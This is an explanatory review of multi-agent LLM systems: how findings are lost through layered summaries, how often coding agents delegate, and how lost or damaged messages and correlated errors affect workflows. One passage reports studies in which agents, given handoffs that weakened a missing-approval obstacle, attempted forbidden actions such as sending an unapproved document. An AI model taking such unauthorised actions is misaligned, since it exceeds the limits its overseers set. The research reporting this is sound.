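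### Why more levels cannot deliver more findings

The model is a tree of agents with findings at the bottom. A finding is any single result the task needs, such as a fact from a web page or the outcome of a test. Each agent receives items from below, writes one summary of them and passes it up. The top agent writes the final answer. The yield, Y, is the expected number of findings that reach the final answer.

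The model assumes that an agent with b items to summarise keeps any one of them with probability

r(b) = C × b^(−δ)

C is the probability that an item survives when it is the only one, so it can't exceed 1. The exponent δ (delta) measures crowding, or how fast the probability of survival falls as the agent receives more items. If δ is 0, the probability stays the same however many items the agent receives.

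Let N be the number of findings and k the number of levels of agents. One level (k = 1) is a single-agent baseline, in which one agent reads everything. With more levels, each agent receives b items, and b^k = N. For 100 findings, a two-level system has ten subagents with ten findings each, and a top agent that reads their ten summaries. Each finding has to survive k summaries, so

Y = N × r(b)^k = N × C^k × (b^k)^(−δ) = C^k × N^(1−δ)

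The crowding term, N^(1−δ), is the same for any number of levels. If δ is 0.34, crowding leaves a single agent with about 21% of 100 findings. In a two-level system, each agent has only ten items and keeps about 46% of them, but a finding must pass through two agents, and 46% of 46% is again 21%. Smaller contexts therefore don't reduce the total loss from crowding, and each level adds another factor of C.

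Delegation also requires briefs, which subagents can misunderstand. Write μ (mu) for the probability that a subagent does the work its brief intended. A system with k levels has k − 1 layers of briefs, which gives the full formula:

Y = C^k × μ^(k−1) × N^(1−δ)

Neither C nor μ can exceed 1, so adding a level can't raise the yield.

This proof depends on the shape of r(b). Suppose agents kept every item when summarising ten or fewer, and lost some only when summarising more. Two levels could then deliver all 100 findings if the subagents understood their briefs, while a single agent would lose some. He allows for this exception and recommends giving each agent as many items as it can summarise with almost no loss.

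The formula also assumes that a finding's chance of surviving a summary doesn't depend on whether it survived earlier ones. But a finding prominent enough to survive one summary is probably more likely to survive the next, so higher levels may lose less than the formula predicts. Summaries may also drop related findings together. This wouldn't necessarily change the average number lost, but an answer could then lack a whole subtopic instead of a few scattered facts.

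### Measuring the three constants

To measure crowding, He used 600 traces of a research agent that searched the web and chose which results to open. A run that found four times as many sources used only about 2.3 times as many. Hard questions could distort this comparison, because they may lead an agent to both find and open more sources.

A better test followed 98,768 web addresses and compared those that arrived when the agent had a similar number of pages still to open. With 6 to 12 pages left to open, the agent eventually used 11.5% of the addresses that arrived when it had seen 5 to 15 others, but only 3.0% of those that arrived when it had seen more than 250. This test gave a δ of 0.341 (95% confidence interval 0.298 to 0.384), or 0.398 when counting only addresses that appeared in the final answer. Crowding may not explain all of this effect, because an agent may try its best searches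 first and get less relevant results later.

C comes from 16,082 steps in which a search returned a numbered list and the agent then wrote its next turn. An item counted as kept if that turn included its address or the distinctive words of its title. In 550 cases the search returned only one result, and the agent kept it 57.1% of the time, so C is 0.571.

That is a weak stand-in for a subagent's report. An agent that rightly ignores a useless search result counts as having lost it, whereas a subagent has usually decided what is relevant before it reports to an orchestrator, so the true C for reports is probably higher. The same data also suggest that one pair of constants may not fit every level. The agent kept about a third of the results whether it received 5 or 41, so δ was only about 0.13 at this step. Most of the crowding loss came later, as the context filled.

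The estimate of μ uses 1,012 traces from the MAST collection and treats any failure in the inter-agent misalignment group as a misunderstood brief. MAST labels whole runs, so the rate per brief has to come from how the share of misaligned runs rises with the number of handoffs, h:

P(misaligned run) = 1 − (1 − α) × (1 − q)^h

Here α is a framework's own base rate of misalignment, and q is the chance that a brief goes wrong. The fit gives μ = 1 − q = 0.939, so about one brief in sixteen goes wrong.

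Nearly all the evidence for this figure comes from the 195 traces of one framework, Magentic-One, where misalignment clearly rose with the number of handoffs. The rise in ChatDev could be due to chance. MetaGPT has 429 traces, but almost all have four handoffs, so they can't show a trend.

The estimate is too pessimistic for several reasons. Runs that go wrong tend to loop, which adds handoffs, and a subagent that misreads its brief often still returns something useful. The misalignment group also includes reasoning-action mismatches, which may not be caused by a brief. Counting only task derailment and ignored input raises μ to 0.977, or about one bad brief in 43. Claude Code now has "forks", subagents that inherit the whole conversation and so don't depend on the brief alone.

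### How extra levels protect the top agent

A subagent's context disappears when the subagent finishes, along with any errors that did not reach its summary. The top agent's context lasts for the whole task, and deleting an item from it takes a lot of computation because the system must reprocess everything after that item. An error that enters the top agent's context can therefore affect all the work that follows.

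Let e be the probability that an item is wrong. A single agent reads all N items, but the top agent in a system with k levels reads only N^(1/k) summaries. If each summary is as likely to be wrong as a single item, the probability that no error enters the top context is

P(clean) = (1 − e)^(N^(1/k))

For 100 findings and an error rate of 2%, the measured constants give these results:

| Levels | Findings delivered | Items the top agent reads | Chance of a clean top context | Findings × chance |
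|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | 100 | 0.13 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 10 | 0.82 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 0.91 | 3.1 |

Two levels give the highest product of findings delivered and the chance of keeping the top context clean. They deliver about half as many findings as a single agent but are six times as likely to keep that context clean. A third level loses nearly half of the remaining findings and adds little protection. The best number of levels grows very slowly with the size of the task, to three for 10,000 findings and four for a million. For 100 findings, two levels are better than one only if more than about 0.7% of items are wrong.

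Multiplying the two columns treats an answer as worthless if a single error enters the top context. That may be fair for a set of accounts, where one wrong entry spoils the total, but a survey of 100 sources can still be useful with one wrong date. If each error spoiled only its own finding, a single agent would deliver about 11.6 correct findings and a two-level system 6.2. Whether a second level helps therefore depends on how much damage one error does. He acknowledges that the penalty is too harsh but does not offer a milder one.

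It is also optimistic to assume that a summary of ten findings is no more likely to be wrong than one finding. If a summary were wrong whenever any finding in it was wrong, the chance of a clean top context with two levels would fall from 0.82 to 0.61, because the ten summaries would contain about 24 findings between them. Two levels would still give the highest product, at 3.9 compared with 1.6 for one level and 2.8 for three. But the top agent would then be safer only because it saw fewer findings, whether right or wrong.

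### How often coding agents delegate

He also examined 8,058 sessions of Claude Code and Codex. Of the 7,244 sessions in which the agent used any tool, only 563 (7.8%) delegated anything. When agents delegated, they started just one subagent about three quarters of the time, and no subagent started subagents of its own.

The paper calls these "production" sessions, but they come from a small group of people. Their session and tool-call counts exactly match those of SyFI's *TraceLab*, a public dataset collected from 52 users between September 2025 and July 2026. The *TraceLab* paper (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset's first release, which recorded 43 developers and came from the research group's own daily use of the two tools.

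Delegation also varies widely with the task and the model, so the 7.8% is not a general rate for coding agents. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found that two Claude models in Claude Code used subagents in 96.5% and 98.9% of trials on questions about large codebases. Two Gemini models in Google's Gemini CLI could also delegate, but did so in about 1% of trials or fewer.

The lack of nesting mostly reflects what the software allowed. Claude Code subagents could not start their own subagents until 10 June 2026, when Anthropic's *v2.1.172* release allowed up to five levels. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026) reports that a July release turned nesting off by default. Nesting was therefore on by default for only about six weeks of the ten-month period. The default now allows three layers of subagents.

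If agents delegate to relieve a crowded context, they should delegate more often as the context fills. A session's tool-call count is a poor test of this, because the log includes subagents' calls, so delegating itself raises the count. The regression slope of +0.65 between tool calls and delegation is therefore misleading.

Counting only the calls made before the first delegation creates the opposite problem. A session that delegated after three calls is given a size of three, however long it ran, while a session that never delegated keeps its full count. Delegation then seems more common in small sessions, with a slope of −0.37.

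The third analysis avoids both errors by examining the sessions round by round. It models whether the agent delegated for the first time in each of 502,718 rounds, using only information from before that round. Doubling the amount of text that tools had returned lowered the odds of delegating by about 3%, after accounting for how many rounds had passed. Most delegation happened near the start.

This is good evidence that a filling context doesn't strongly affect delegation, but it can't rule out a weak effect. Many sessions that run for a long time without delegating never would, perhaps because the task didn't suit it. The measure also counts all the text that tools returned, including text no longer in the context. When a context nears its limit, coding agents compact it by replacing earlier content with a summary. Zhu and colleagues found that this happened in only 9.7% of sessions, but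 long sessions contribute the most rounds to the analysis.

### The crossover at 403 findings

Delegation can also save money. An agent rereads its context at every step, so if a single agent's context only grew, its total cost would rise with the square of the number of findings, N. Because agents compact their contexts, actual token use rose more slowly, as N^1.39. This is still faster than linear growth, so several short contexts can cost less than one long one.

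He therefore compared how many findings one-level and two-level systems deliver for the same money. Two levels deliver 53.6% as many findings from the same material (C × μ), but they cost less, so the same budget covers more material. The systems break even when the budget lets a single agent cover 403 findings. By the paper's cost formula, two levels can cover about 1,040 for the same money, and both systems deliver about 30. With a larger budget, two levels deliver more, but only if the task has hundreds more useful findings to gather. If the number of findings is fixed, the single agent still delivers more.

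The crossover is very uncertain. It falls to 246 if subagents understand every brief, and to 15 if we also add the penalty for errors, assuming the 4.6% rate at which Claude Code's tools returned them. Companies' advice is nearer the low end. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* suggests delegating when a task involves ten or more files or at least three independent pieces of work, though files and findings are different units.

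With a threshold of 403 findings, about 4.5% of the sessions were large enough to justify delegating, and plausible changes to the model's constants give a range of 0.7% to 11.3%. Agents delegated in 7.8% of sessions, which is within that range. This is weak support for the model, because agents could delegate about as often as it implies and still choose the wrong sessions.

The comparison may also be biased against delegation on large tasks, because in the model a single agent summarises its findings only once. The average tool result was 4,194 characters, so 403 of them would total about 420,000 tokens. Codex contexts in the TraceLab data rarely went much beyond 230,000 tokens, so a single Codex agent would have to compact its context at least once and would lose findings each time.

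### A task where handing over helped

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about splitting work. In its model, an agent makes more mistakes per step as its context grows. Handing over to a new agent resets the context but may lose information, so it helps when it prevents more failures than it causes.

They tested this on a bookkeeping task with gpt-oss-20b, a small model. The agent had to keep a running balance, and some transactions referred to earlier ones only by an ID number. As a single agent's context grew from under 2,000 tokens to over 36,000, its error rate per transaction rose from 2.7% to 71%. In the alternative, a new agent took over every five transactions, starting from a short note with the balance, any money on hold and the last twelve transactions.

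| Transactions | Correct final balance, one agent | Correct final balance, new agent every five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

Anchan and Sen also estimated that splitting the work should start to outperform a single agent at about ten transactions. They based this on the single agent's error rates in these same runs and a separate measurement of how much each handoff adds to the chance of failure. All three results are consistent with the estimate, but none was near ten transactions, and the researchers settled the details of the calculation only after all the runs were complete. Each handoff added only about a 3.5% chance of failure, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. By contrast, the constants in the tree model imply that a second level loses 46% of findings.

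The difference between the tasks probably explains much of this gap. In bookkeeping, the outgoing agent knows exactly what its successor needs and can fit it in a short note. A research agent may not know which of several hundred pages will matter. The error rate also rose so sharply with context length that keeping contexts short brought a gain, which the tree model's formula for crowding rules out. A stronger model might cope much better with 36,000 tokens, which would move the crossover to longer tasks.

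Long contexts can also damage one ability while leaving another intact. In a separate test, the same model solved arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Its arithmetic didn't get noticeably worse, but 25.5% of the time it left out the answer line it had been told to include. It never left the line out when the context was short.

### Summaries of summaries

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) provides the best independent evidence on repeated summarising. The experiment used 56 small games whose hidden rules a designer could state in 300 characters. Either one agent played a game eight times and remembered everything, or eight agents played it once each, with each leaving a 300-character note for the next. Across six models, the chains failed to pass on 19% to 48% of what a single agent gained from experience.

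Two further arrangements help to locate the loss. These are the average scores of GPT-6.1 Sol, out of 5, in the later rounds of the ten games where it lost the most:

| What the next player has | Score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one round of play | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the full record of all rounds | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of all rounds (one agent throughout) | 4.24 |

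A new agent with the full record did as well as one that had played every round. Fitting the record into 300 characters lowered performance somewhat, but writing each note from the previous note lowered it far more. This second step accounted for 70% of the loss for this model and 82% for the stronger GPT-6 Astra, but only 40% for a weaker model. Asking for evidence or a structured list of open questions helped little. Allowing 1,500 characters raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 1.65 to 3.83.

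These results support the claim that each extra round of summarising loses information, but also suggest that 0.571 is too low a value of C for finished conclusions. When one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a fact correctly, the next note did so 89% of the time. If C were 0.89 instead of 0.571, a two-level system would deliver about 84% as many findings as a single agent, rather than 54%. The 89% somewhat overstates how well the notes preserved facts, because the next player could sometimes rediscover a fact that the note had left out.

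The chains were much worse at working out rules that took several rounds to understand. A player might see something puzzling and leave it out of the note because it didn't seem important. The next player then had nothing to compare with its own observations. The same could happen in a tree if two subagents each found half of a pattern and neither thought its half worth reporting. Liu recommends keeping the original record outside the agents' contexts and letting whoever writes the next summary read it.

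Older research also found that repeated rewriting changes content. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that longer chains of translation between models usually distorted a text more. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) passed texts through 100 retellings and concluded that the chain filtered them in ways human readers might not notice or might even prefer.

### Findings that survive but lose their force

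Counting how many findings reach the top misses the ones that arrive weakened. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to a finding that should stop an action. In one example, a reviewing agent notices that a document can't go to an outside company because it lacks security approval. The handoff mentions the missing approval but describes it as a formality, and the next agent tries to send the document. A measure that only checks whether a summary mentions an item, like the one behind C, would count this finding as kept.

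The researchers used 1,296 runs in which the reviewer had correctly identified such an obstacle. When the handoff passed the obstacle on directly, it always kept its force. In a set of tests on compression, a light summary weakened or dropped the obstacle in 25% of runs, although no agent then took a forbidden action. In the main experiment, compression over several simulated stages weakened or dropped it in 97.2% of runs, and agents attempted the forbidden action in 31.9%. These figures don't show how often ordinary handoffs weaken or drop findings, because the researchers chose how each handoff would rewrite the finding and a single model response simulated all the stages.

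The group then restored the full description of each obstacle in 64 handoffs: that work had to stop, what was missing, who could resolve it and what to do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Telling the next agent to check for authorisation reduced the rate to 1.6% but left the handoffs unrepaired. A run can therefore end safely even when a summary has turned a requirement into a suggestion, but any later agent that relies on that summary could still take a forbidden action.

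## What happens when messages between agents are lost or damaged

An agent's summary can leave out a finding even when the message arrives intact. Messages can also be lost, delayed or cut short in transit, especially when agents run on different machines. Zhou and colleagues studied these problems in more than 29,000 runs using fault injection, which means deliberately introducing an error at a chosen point to see what happens. Their software intercepted messages between agents and dropped, delayed or changed them. It did not directly alter the agents' reasoning or tools.

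The 100 tasks covered online shopping, website administration, a Reddit-style forum, repairs to real software, and office work. The agents used one of three models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B or the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers ran every combination three times and matched the runs with faults to runs without any.

### Three workflows and three places for a fault

The sequential layout is a line of four agents: a planner, a worker, a verifier and a decision agent. The two-path layout adds a direct link from the worker to the decision agent. In the hierarchical layout, a supervisor instructs the worker, checks the work and makes the decision itself.

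The faults affected three kinds of message. A request carries an instruction or a tool call that later work needs. A returned observation contains what a tool or website produced. An evidence handoff passes the worker's results to the agent that will check or use them. If the task is to identify two books and the request is lost, the worker never looks for the titles. The task can still succeed after the loss of an evidence handoff if the titles, which the worker has already found, reach the decision agent some other way.

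The main experiment used six faults. One dropped the request, and the other five affected the evidence handoff: the message disappeared, missed its deadline, was replaced by an outdated one, arrived with altered content, or arrived readable but incomplete.

Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2% ended in a failed task, but results differed greatly among the three layouts. Runs with a fault succeeded 53.0% of the time in the two-path layout, 3.3% in the sequential layout and 3.2% in the hierarchical one. Difficult tasks don't explain the failures, because even when the matching run without a fault had succeeded, a fault caused failure about 97% of the time in the sequential and hierarchical layouts. In the two-path layout, that figure was 37% to 62%, depending on the model.

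### Where the second path helps

Nearly all of the two-path layout's advantage comes from faults in the message that hands off the worker's evidence. When that message was lost, the two-path layout's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than the sequential layout's and 66.6 points higher than the hierarchical layout's. When the message's content was changed, the advantage was about 42 points. When the fault affected a request or a returned observation, the layouts differed by less than one point. The direct link starts at the worker, so it can't restore anything lost before the worker had its evidence.

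The overall figures therefore depend heavily on the choice of faults, since five of the six in the main experiment affected the one message that has a backup. If a lost message were equally likely to be a request, an observation or an evidence handoff, the second path would raise success by about 22 points. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how often each kind of loss happens in real systems. They also simulated low-level network problems separately, and 36% of those runs had no effect the agents could have noticed. Corrupted network packets never led an agent to accept altered text, so damaged evidence may come more often from the software that passes messages between agents than from the network.

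The design of the second path also guaranteed much of the result. The direct link forwarded a copy of the evidence from before the fault, so it always carried good information, and the layout with that link survived a lost handoff. The sequential layout didn't survive one. It had no other path and, in the main experiment, no extra protection such as automatic resending.

How well the decision agent would use the surviving copy was less predictable. After a lost handoff, success in the two-path layout ranged from 93% to 100% across the three models on forum tasks, but from 43% to 100% on office tasks and from 0% to 53% on shopping. An intact copy often failed to help when a damaged one arrived as well. These are the failure rates in the two-path layout:

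| Tasks | Evidence altered | Evidence incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 99.6% | 53.0% |
| Forum | 66.7% | 97.7% |
| Office work | 33.3% | 100% |
| Software repair | 3.1% | 100% |

Some of these failures are probably due to the scoring, which for some tasks required the expected evidence as well as the right answer. In one forum run, the verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The run counted as a failure even though the final answer was correct. The decision agent may also have relied on the damaged copy in some runs, and the published results don't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a second path did not reliably protect the workflow when no agent rejected the bad evidence.

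### A later chance to look again

A workflow can also recover lost information by collecting it again. The website-administration tasks show this best. These are DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rates on them after the loss of each kind of message:

| Layout | Request lost | Observation lost | Evidence handoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
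| Two-path | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

In these tasks, the agents repeatedly use tools to read tables on the website. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 sequential and hierarchical runs in which an observation was lost. A later table arrived in 82 of them, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The 28 runs in which no later table arrived all failed. The agents had finished reading by the time of the evidence handoff, and none of the matching runs that lost the handoff used a tool again.

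The forum, software and office workflows had no such loop. When they lost a request or an observation, every run failed in all three layouts. A diagram of who can write to whom wouldn't show this difference, because it leaves out whether an agent will return to the source.

### What the result says about hierarchy

The sequential layout, which has no supervisor, did just as badly (3.3%) as the hierarchy (3.2%). In both layouts, the worker's evidence had only one way to reach the final decision. The comparison therefore shows the value of a second path, but it provides almost no evidence for or against using a supervisor.

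Testing hierarchy itself would require a supervisor with two routes to the same evidence. The study's hierarchical layout has only one worker and one level of delegation, so it can't show what happens when several subagents report overlapping findings or when summaries pass through more levels. The results also don't show how well a structure works when an agent produces wrong content. If the worker made a mistake, both paths would carry it. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* studies this kind of failure.

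### Changing the layout or the model

Zhou and colleagues also compared changing the structure with changing the model on 1,408 matched cases. Switching to the two-path layout recovered 19.3% to 27.0% of failures, while switching the model recovered 0.2% to 4.5%. The two changes mostly recovered different cases.

This is to be expected, since a model can't use evidence that never enters its context. A stronger model might notice that something is missing and ask for it, if the workflow allows it. The experiment can't rule that out, because all three models in the study are well behind the best current ones. Model choice also made a substantial difference within the two-path layout, where the information was still available.

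Other studies also found that a better model is a poor substitute for a better structure. AgentChaos, a 2026 tool that damages the responses a model returns to an agent, tested four multi-agent systems with four models each. On a programming benchmark, a pipeline called MapCoder lost 46 to 49 percentage points, while the other three systems lost 15 to 24. MapCoder came last with every model, but the order of the other three varied, although the project's website says the ranking is identical for all four models. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), which based its mix of tool faults on incidents in 1,774 software repositories, also concludes that larger scale doesn't provide fault tolerance.

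Model choice matters much more when the agents themselves lose the messages. In *CypherMAS*, Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy (2026) gave each of 25 agents a coded message that only one other agent could decode. Agents could write only to their neighbours, so they had to relay one another's messages. The researchers injected no faults. With the agents in a line, ignored requests made up 23% of all messages for gpt-oss-20b, 0.2% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and none for Qwen3.8-27B.

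Structure still affected the better models. With a fixed message format, 55% of the Qwen3.8-27B agents in a line got their message decoded, compared with 100% in a star, where no message has to cross more than two links. Letting the agents in the line write freely raised their figure to 96%, so message format mattered too.

### Failures without an error signal

When a message disappears, an agent may be left waiting and the system may report a timeout. An incomplete message can look perfectly normal. Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the run continues past the fault without anything rejecting the message or stopping the run, and the task later fails. Among the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% were silent, but the rate depended strongly on the fault:

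| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Evidence incomplete | 76.2% |
| Evidence altered | 26.3% |
| Outdated evidence replayed | 10.0% |
| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence handoff lost or past its deadline | 0% |

The overall 20.7% depends on the mix of faults injected, so it may not match the rate in ordinary runs. About a third of the failures also lacked complete records. *MAESTRO* (2026), which examined failures in multi-agent runs without injecting communication faults, found that 75.2% were silent, with no explicit system failure. The two studies define silence differently, which may explain part of the gap. The gap could also arise if lost and late messages, which are easy to notice, are rarer in ordinary runs than in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

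The second path prevented many failures, but few of the silent ones. This comparison uses matched runs with complete records:

| Layout | Runs that failed visibly | Runs that failed silently | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 77.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% |
| Two-path | 15.5% | 16.6% | 51.6% |

The silent share of failures rose from 18.6% to 51.6% because the second path cut the rate of visible failures per run by more than 60 percentage points, but the rate of silent failures by only one. Someone who judged the two-path layout by its error messages would therefore greatly overestimate the improvement. Altered or incomplete evidence caused 94.8% of the silent failures that remained.

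AgentChaos found that cutting a model's response to 30% of its length did more harm than a server error, because the shortened text still looked like a valid answer. Attempts to diagnose this fault succeeded only 4.3% of the time.

A complete trace doesn't make diagnosis easy either. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) injected ten types of fault into five agent systems and asked models to identify them from the traces. The best model they tested, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right type in 24.8% of cases. A fault-free trace of the same task helped with some types, such as an oversized response that filled the context. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* produces both kinds of trace, but its users have to compare them by hand.

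### Resending and checking

Zhou and colleagues also tested two kinds of protection. The first resends lost messages and ignores duplicates. The second checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent, and collects it again if it isn't. Of 106 failures without protection, the first recovered 72 and the second recovered only the other 34, so a system that only resends messages would remain exposed to incomplete ones.

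The source of replacement evidence also matters. Another copy of corrupted evidence contains the same error, but evidence collected again from the website may not. On a small set of forum tasks, checking evidence and collecting it again raised the success rate from 44.4% to 77.8% when evidence was incomplete, and from 33.3% to 77.8% when it was altered. This fully restored the success rate, which was also 77.8% without any fault.

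To find the limits of recovery, the researchers let the same fault affect more and more of the workflow. Each entry is the number of successful runs out of 18, without protection and then with both kinds:

| What the fault affected | Sequential | Two-path |
|---|---|---|
| The first evidence handoff | 0 → 18 | 18 → 18 |
| That handoff and the messages sent to repair it | 0 → 0 | 18 → 18 |
| Every path for evidence | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

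In the first row, the sequential layout with protection does as well as the two-path layout. A developer can therefore get much of the benefit of a second path by adding a check and a way to collect the evidence again, as long as the same fault doesn't affect the repair. AgentChaos reports a similar limit. The more robust systems lost their advantage over the pipeline when faults damaged every model response instead of just some of them.

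Checks can also find errors in runs that still succeed. In a separate, targeted test of the evidence checks, the unprotected two-path layout completed every task despite the faults, but an agent had accepted incorrect evidence in 97.2% of those runs. The checks eliminated these mistakes. They added little overhead to normal runs because the workflow collected evidence again only when a check failed, which saved 13% to 15% of its network requests compared with always collecting evidence twice.

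### Shared pools, review loops and merging

Existing agent systems have other ways to recover information. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injected 15 types of fault into three of them. MetaGPT writes programs using a sequence of agents that share a message pool. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and a judge can send an answer back for correction. In Camel, two agents exchange messages, here to shop on a simulated website. The researchers took the tasks that each system could normally complete and measured how many it still completed after a fault.

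MetaGPT kept more than 93% of its successes under what Jia and colleagues call communication faults, which were duplicated, looping or misdirected messages. None of these faults removed information, and MetaGPT's ordinary code filters them out before an agent has to deal with them, so the result doesn't contradict the 3% in the sequential layout.

When a fault removed essential information from messages, MetaGPT still completed over 90% of its tasks, while Camel completed about 67%. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to MetaGPT's shared pool, where a later agent can look up what a message left out. But MetaGPT was writing short programs and Camel was doing shopping tasks, so the difference in tasks could account for some of the gap.

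Review loops helped systems recover from bad plans. When the researchers inserted a plan that could not work, Table-Critic kept over 89% of its successes, while MetaGPT kept 44% with DeepSeek-V3 and 56% with GPT-5. But a loop protects the system only if the judge actually checks the work. In another test, the researchers told Table-Critic's judge to trust the answering agent completely, then inserted errors into that agent's reasoning. With GPT-5, the system kept only 6% of its successes because the judge followed the instruction. With the weaker DeepSeek-V3, it kept 71% because the judge often disobeyed. A more capable model can therefore make a system less robust when its instructions are faulty.

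Extra paths can also cause losses where they meet. *AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which one agent specifies a verified software image and another specifies a different one. A third agent combines their messages into a valid configuration that leaves out the verified image. Across four older or smaller models, layouts with merging branches lost more such requirements than simple lines of agents did. Layout explained 7% to 40% of the variation in whether a marked piece of information survived.

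In Zhou and colleagues' two-path layout, both links normally carry the same evidence, so if one copy is lost, the decision agent can use the other. Mazumder and colleagues' branches carry different requirements, and the agent that merges them can drop one even when every message arrives.

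## Which structures contain a wrong answer and which spread it

A second path to the final decision protects against a lost message but not against the worker's mistake. Whether a wrong answer reaches the final output depends on how many agents could make one and whether anything catches it.

Suppose ten agents each do one part of a job, and each gets its part wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least one part is wrong is

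1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 = 40%

Now suppose an orchestrator checks every part and catches four in five errors. Each part then has a 1% chance of containing an error that nobody caught, and the probability for the whole job falls to

1 − (1 − 0.01)^10 = 9.6%

For n agents with an error rate of e, and a check that catches a share d of the errors, the formula is

P(at least one uncaught error) = 1 − (1 − e × (1 − d))^n

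*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026), a theoretical paper that compares agent systems with gene networks, derives error probabilities for agents with and without a central check. When errors are rare, the probability that at least one error gets past the check is close to n × e × (1 − d), where n is the number of agents, e is each agent's error rate, and d is the share of errors the check catches. Doubling the number of agents therefore roughly doubles this probability, and halving the share of errors the check misses roughly halves it.

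### When the checker makes the same mistakes

These calculations assume that agents' errors are independent, which may not hold when the agents are copies of one model and overlook the same things. If an orchestrator that shares its subagents' model catches only one in five errors instead of four in five, 34% of jobs contain an uncaught error, which is not much better than with no check.

Another kind of check is to have a second agent repeat the work and compare the answers. If each agent is wrong with probability p, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors, then

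P(both wrong) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p at 5%, both agents are wrong in 0.25% of runs if their errors are independent, but in 2.6% if the correlation is 0.5. If the correlation is 1, the figure is 5%, and the second agent adds nothing. (This assumes that two wrong agents give the same wrong answer. If their answers differ, the comparison still raises an alarm.)

If the ten workers always err in the same runs, only 5% of jobs contain an error, compared with 40% if their errors are independent. But every part of those jobs is wrong, and the agents may all agree. Correlated errors matter most when agents vote on a single question. Six or more of the ten would be wrong in about three runs per million if their errors were independent, but in 5% of runs if they always erred together.

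Mixing different models should make errors less correlated, but the evidence that this helps is weak. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues tested six mixed teams of peers on a web-research benchmark. On average, the mixed teams scored 2 percentage points higher than teams using only the stronger model. Replacing one of three GPT-5 agents with the much weaker GPT-5 nano raised accuracy from 50% to 56%, but the benchmark had only 100 questions, so chance could explain the gain. Each team also drew its models from one company, and the researchers did not report how often the agents made the same mistake.

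### What "17.2 times" measures

Kim and colleagues also made the broadest comparison of how errors behave in different architectures. They tested a single agent and four kinds of team: independent, decentralised, centralised and hybrid. The independent design has no check on errors, since its final step joins the agents' outputs without comparing them. The April 2026 version of the paper covers 260 configurations across nine models and six benchmarks, up from 180 configurations in an earlier version. All architectures had the same tools and total token budget.

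The paper's best-known result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while centralised coordination limits this to 4.4 times. These figures are easy to misread. They come from an analysis of the tokens in the traces, which estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause. The paper also defines a more intuitive measure, the team's failure rate divided by a single agent's. The third column below calculates this from the average success rates:

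| Architecture | Tasks completed | Failures relative to one agent | Amplification in the traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

A single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks, so even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.9 times as often. Independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often. The paper gives a range of roughly 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than the averages imply. Banu compares theoretical limits on error with the figures 17.2 and 4.4, but those figures don't measure the probability of a wrong answer, so the comparison can't confirm the theory.

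A third measure, the rate of factual errors, relates more directly to containment. Architectures in which agents check each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent teams made 4.6% more. This fits the arithmetic, in which an unchecked team does worst. However, the three independent agents shared one agent's token budget, so some of their failures may come from having fewer tokens to reason with.

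Whether a team beat a single agent depended more on the task than on the architecture. On financial analysis, even independent teams beat a single agent by 57%, and centralised teams beat it by 81%. On a Minecraft planning task, where each step depends on the one before, independent teams did 70% worse than a single agent and centralised teams did 50% worse. One agent could do the planning work in three steps, and a central check did not make up for splitting it.

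Kim and colleagues then built a statistical model to predict success from the task, the language model and measures of coordination. It explained 37.3% of the variation in success on configurations not used to fit it. A much simpler model, which used only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36.0%, so the detailed measures of coordination added almost nothing. Error amplification had no significant effect of its own in the full model (p = 0.658), but it could still be harmful. The researchers gave each architecture one amplification value for all tasks, and with only five values, the model can hardly separate the effect of amplification from the effects of other differences between the architectures.

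The predictive model was better at ranking architectures than at predicting scores, and it picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations. But for three newer language models on the web-research benchmark, it picked the hybrid every time, when a centralised or decentralised team actually performed best.

### One faulty agent in six systems

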